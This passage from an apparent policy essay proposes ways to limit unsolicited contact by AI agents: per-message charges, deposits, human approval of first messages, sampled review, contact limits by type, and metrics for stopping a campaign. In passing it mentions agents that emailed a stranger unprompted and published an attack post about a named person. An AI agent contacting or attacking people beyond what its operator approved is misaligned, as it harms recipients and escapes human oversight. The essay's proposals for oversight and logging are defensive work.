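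Charging senders money works better than requiring them to use computing time. The firm in the earlier example earns an average of 2 cents from each message and spends 1 cent to send it. Each message takes about 3.5 cents' worth of the recipient's time, so an extra charge of 5 cents for each message to a stranger would exceed the recipient's loss.

| Sender | Messages | Gain without the charge | Gain with the charge |
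|---|---|---|---|
| Firm writing to its whole list | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | −$40,000 |
| Firm writing only to good prospects | 100,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Person asking strangers about a family photograph | 20 | No money involved | Pays $1 |

The charge makes the mass mailing unprofitable but leaves the targeted one profitable, so the firm has a reason not to contact 900,000 people even if AI makes writing to them almost free. The person with the photograph pays only a dollar to send 20 letters.

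The payment could also go to the recipient. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes that the sender put down a deposit, which the recipient keeps if the message wasted her time and can return if it didn't. If half of the 20 strangers are pleased to hear about the photograph and return the 5 cents, the letters cost 50 cents. The firm gets very little back, and on the earlier assumptions, the people it bothers receive more than their time was worth.

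Some recipients would keep every deposit, even when they welcomed the message. The larger obstacle is that senders, recipients and email providers would all have to join a payment system before it was useful to any of them, and ordinary email still has no such system.

A charge might also reduce fraud. The attorneys general say that Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts last year and lost nearly $2 billion to them, an average reported loss of just under 7 cents per call or text. A 10-cent charge would exceed that average. But many losses go unreported, and fraudsters could still profit by targeting rich people with calls or by sending messages through stolen accounts.

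A charge on political messages raises the same free-speech concerns as an opt-in rule, and rich campaigns could pay it more easily. A five-cent charge on each of the 1.1 million Wisconsin texts would have come to $55,000, about two thirds of the reported $84,000 cost. Making the first text to each voter free would reduce rich campaigns' advantage.

### Requiring a person to approve

A human approval rule addresses contact that no person chose to make and messages that nobody checked for errors. It requires a person to review the first message to any stranger, the agent to stop when the recipient refuses, and the operator to keep a log.

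Human reviewers should check who will receive a message as well as what it says. A reviewer who saw only the text of AI Village's email to Rob Pike might have approved it as harmless praise. Asking why Pike should receive it at all would have been more useful. Public posts about a named person need the same review, since the attack on Shambaugh appeared on a blog.

A rule that agents stop at refusal should cover refusals in any wording and apply to every agent and address the operator uses. An agent that cannot read replies should not write to strangers, because it would miss refusals. Silence is harder to interpret, but one follow-up is a reasonable maximum, since people who ignored two messages are unlikely to welcome a third.

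A log should record the operator's instructions, where the agent found the address, who approved the message, and every reply. In Shambaugh's case, such a log could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. A log that the operator can edit is much weaker evidence, so the platform that runs the agent should keep a copy and limit how long it stores recipients' details.

The evidence for requiring human approval comes from individual cases. AI Village and the attack on Shambaugh show what can happen without it, but no experiment has compared agents that need approval with agents that don't.

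AI developers' usage policies cover only some of these issues. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit spam, political campaigning, and automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires consumer-facing chatbots and agents to disclose at the start of a session that they are AI, and requires human review of advice in fields such as law and medicine. Neither company generally requires a person to approve an agent's first message to a stranger. Developers can enforce such policies only on systems they host, so an operator who downloads an open model can ignore them.

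### How approval becomes routine clicking

To review a 200-word email carefully, a person needs about 50 seconds to read it and might need another 30 to check the recipient and the main claims. At that pace, a reviewer gets through 45 emails an hour, or 360 in an eight-hour day. If the agent drafts 5,000 emails a day, the operator needs 14 reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than six seconds for each email.

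The reviewer's attention also suffers because most drafts are fine. If one draft in a hundred is bad, she approves dozens in a row without finding a problem, and approving becomes a habit. Suppose she catches 90% of bad drafts when she reads carefully and 10% when she clicks through. If she reviews 5,000 drafts in a day, 50 are bad, and she lets 5 of them through by reading carefully or 45 by clicking. Either way, the log lists each one she let through as approved by a human. People who send political texts already have even less time per message. At 2,000 texts an hour, a sender has 1.8 seconds for each, which is too short to read much before pressing the button.

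Real review also costs money. At $20 an hour, an 80-second review costs 44 cents, while the firm in the example earns 2 cents per message. A strict approval rule would therefore end the firm's mass mailing, much as a large charge would, without burdening someone whose agent writes to ten people a week. A regulator who wants that result should say so. If operators can count a click as approval, the rule won't reduce volume or catch errors.

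For contact that is lawful at high volume, such as campaign texts, it makes more sense for a person to approve the opening message, the contact list and the agent's instructions, and then check a random sample of conversations. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no serious errors, the rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. That still allows up to 100 serious errors in 10,000 conversations, so a larger campaign needs a larger sample. The operator can test its reviewers by adding drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch.

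### Matching the limits to the contact

The limits in the table are judgements based on the harm each type of contact can do, how many people it reaches, and whether the recipient can easily end it. They apply in addition to any consent rule.

| Contact | Disclosure | Sender identity | Volume | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales call | AI, company and purpose in the first sentence | Authenticated number, vetted customer | One call, with one retry if nobody answers | Script and list, then sampled calls |
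| AI sales email to strangers | AI, company and purpose at the top | Signed operator code | One follow-up, and a charge or complaint limit | Message and list, then a sample |
| Political text | AI, campaign and aim in the opening text | Number registered to the campaign | One opening text and one follow-up | Opening text, list and instructions, then sampled replies |
| Agent with an open-ended goal | AI, and a way to reach the operator | Signed operator code | A few new people a day | Every first message and every post about a named person |
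| Assistant messaging its own user | A short reason for the message | The app's own account | A daily budget that the user sets | Before it writes to anyone else |
| Companion messaging its own user | A reminder that it is AI, and no claims of loneliness | The app's own account | One message, then silence until the user replies | Types of message in advance, with stricter rules for minors |

Agents with open-ended goals get the strictest approval rule because their operators cannot predict whom the agents will contact. The rule is practical because such an agent rarely needs to write to thousands of strangers. Campaign texts reach far more people but vary less, so having a person approve a sample of them is a reasonable substitute.

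The table has no row for fraud because fraudsters would ignore all of these limits. Phone companies, platforms and banks have to restrain fraudsters by vetting customers, closing accounts quickly and delaying suspicious payments.

### What to measure and when to stop

Operators should decide what would make them stop a campaign before it starts, because they will always have a reason to continue one that is making money. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of an AI sales agent on company websites, provides a useful model for checking an agent's conduct. Human auditors reviewed a random sample that included 2,000 of the agent's conversations, plus every conversation that a visitor complained about or an automated monitor flagged, without knowing which system had produced each one. They looked for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers, banned tactics, and failures to disclose or to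 hand over to a person when asked.

Those visitors had come to the website themselves. An operator that contacts strangers should also track refusals and what happens to people who never reply.

| Measure | How to count it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Requests to stop, per 100 people contacted | Pause above 2 and review the list |
| Contact after a refusal | Any later message from any of the operator's agents | Stop at the first case until the fault is fixed |
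| Complaints | Spam reports, per 1,000 messages delivered | Pause above 1, stop at 3 |
| Errors | Serious false claims or wrong recipients in a random sample of 300 | Pause at the first, stop at 3 |
| Failure to disclose | AI identity denied or evaded when someone asks | Stop at the first case |
| Outcomes | Difference from a random group that received nothing | Stop if any plausible benefit is too small to justify the contact |

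The complaint limits follow Google's. The other numbers are starting points that an operator should adjust as evidence comes in. One complaint in the first 50 messages is a rate of 2%, but with so few messages it could easily be bad luck. If the true rate were one per thousand, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more complaints in the first 1,000 messages, so an operator who gets that many should stop and find out what is wrong.

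The uncontacted group matters because some people would have acted anyway. Suppose the firm in the example leaves a random 100,000 people off its list and finds 4 purchases among them, compared with 10 per 100,000 people contacted. The messages then caused about 6 purchases per 100,000, and each message earned 1.2 cents instead of 2. With only 4 purchases in the uncontacted group, the true figure could be anywhere from one to ten, so the firm would need a larger comparison group to tell whether the mailing pays at all.
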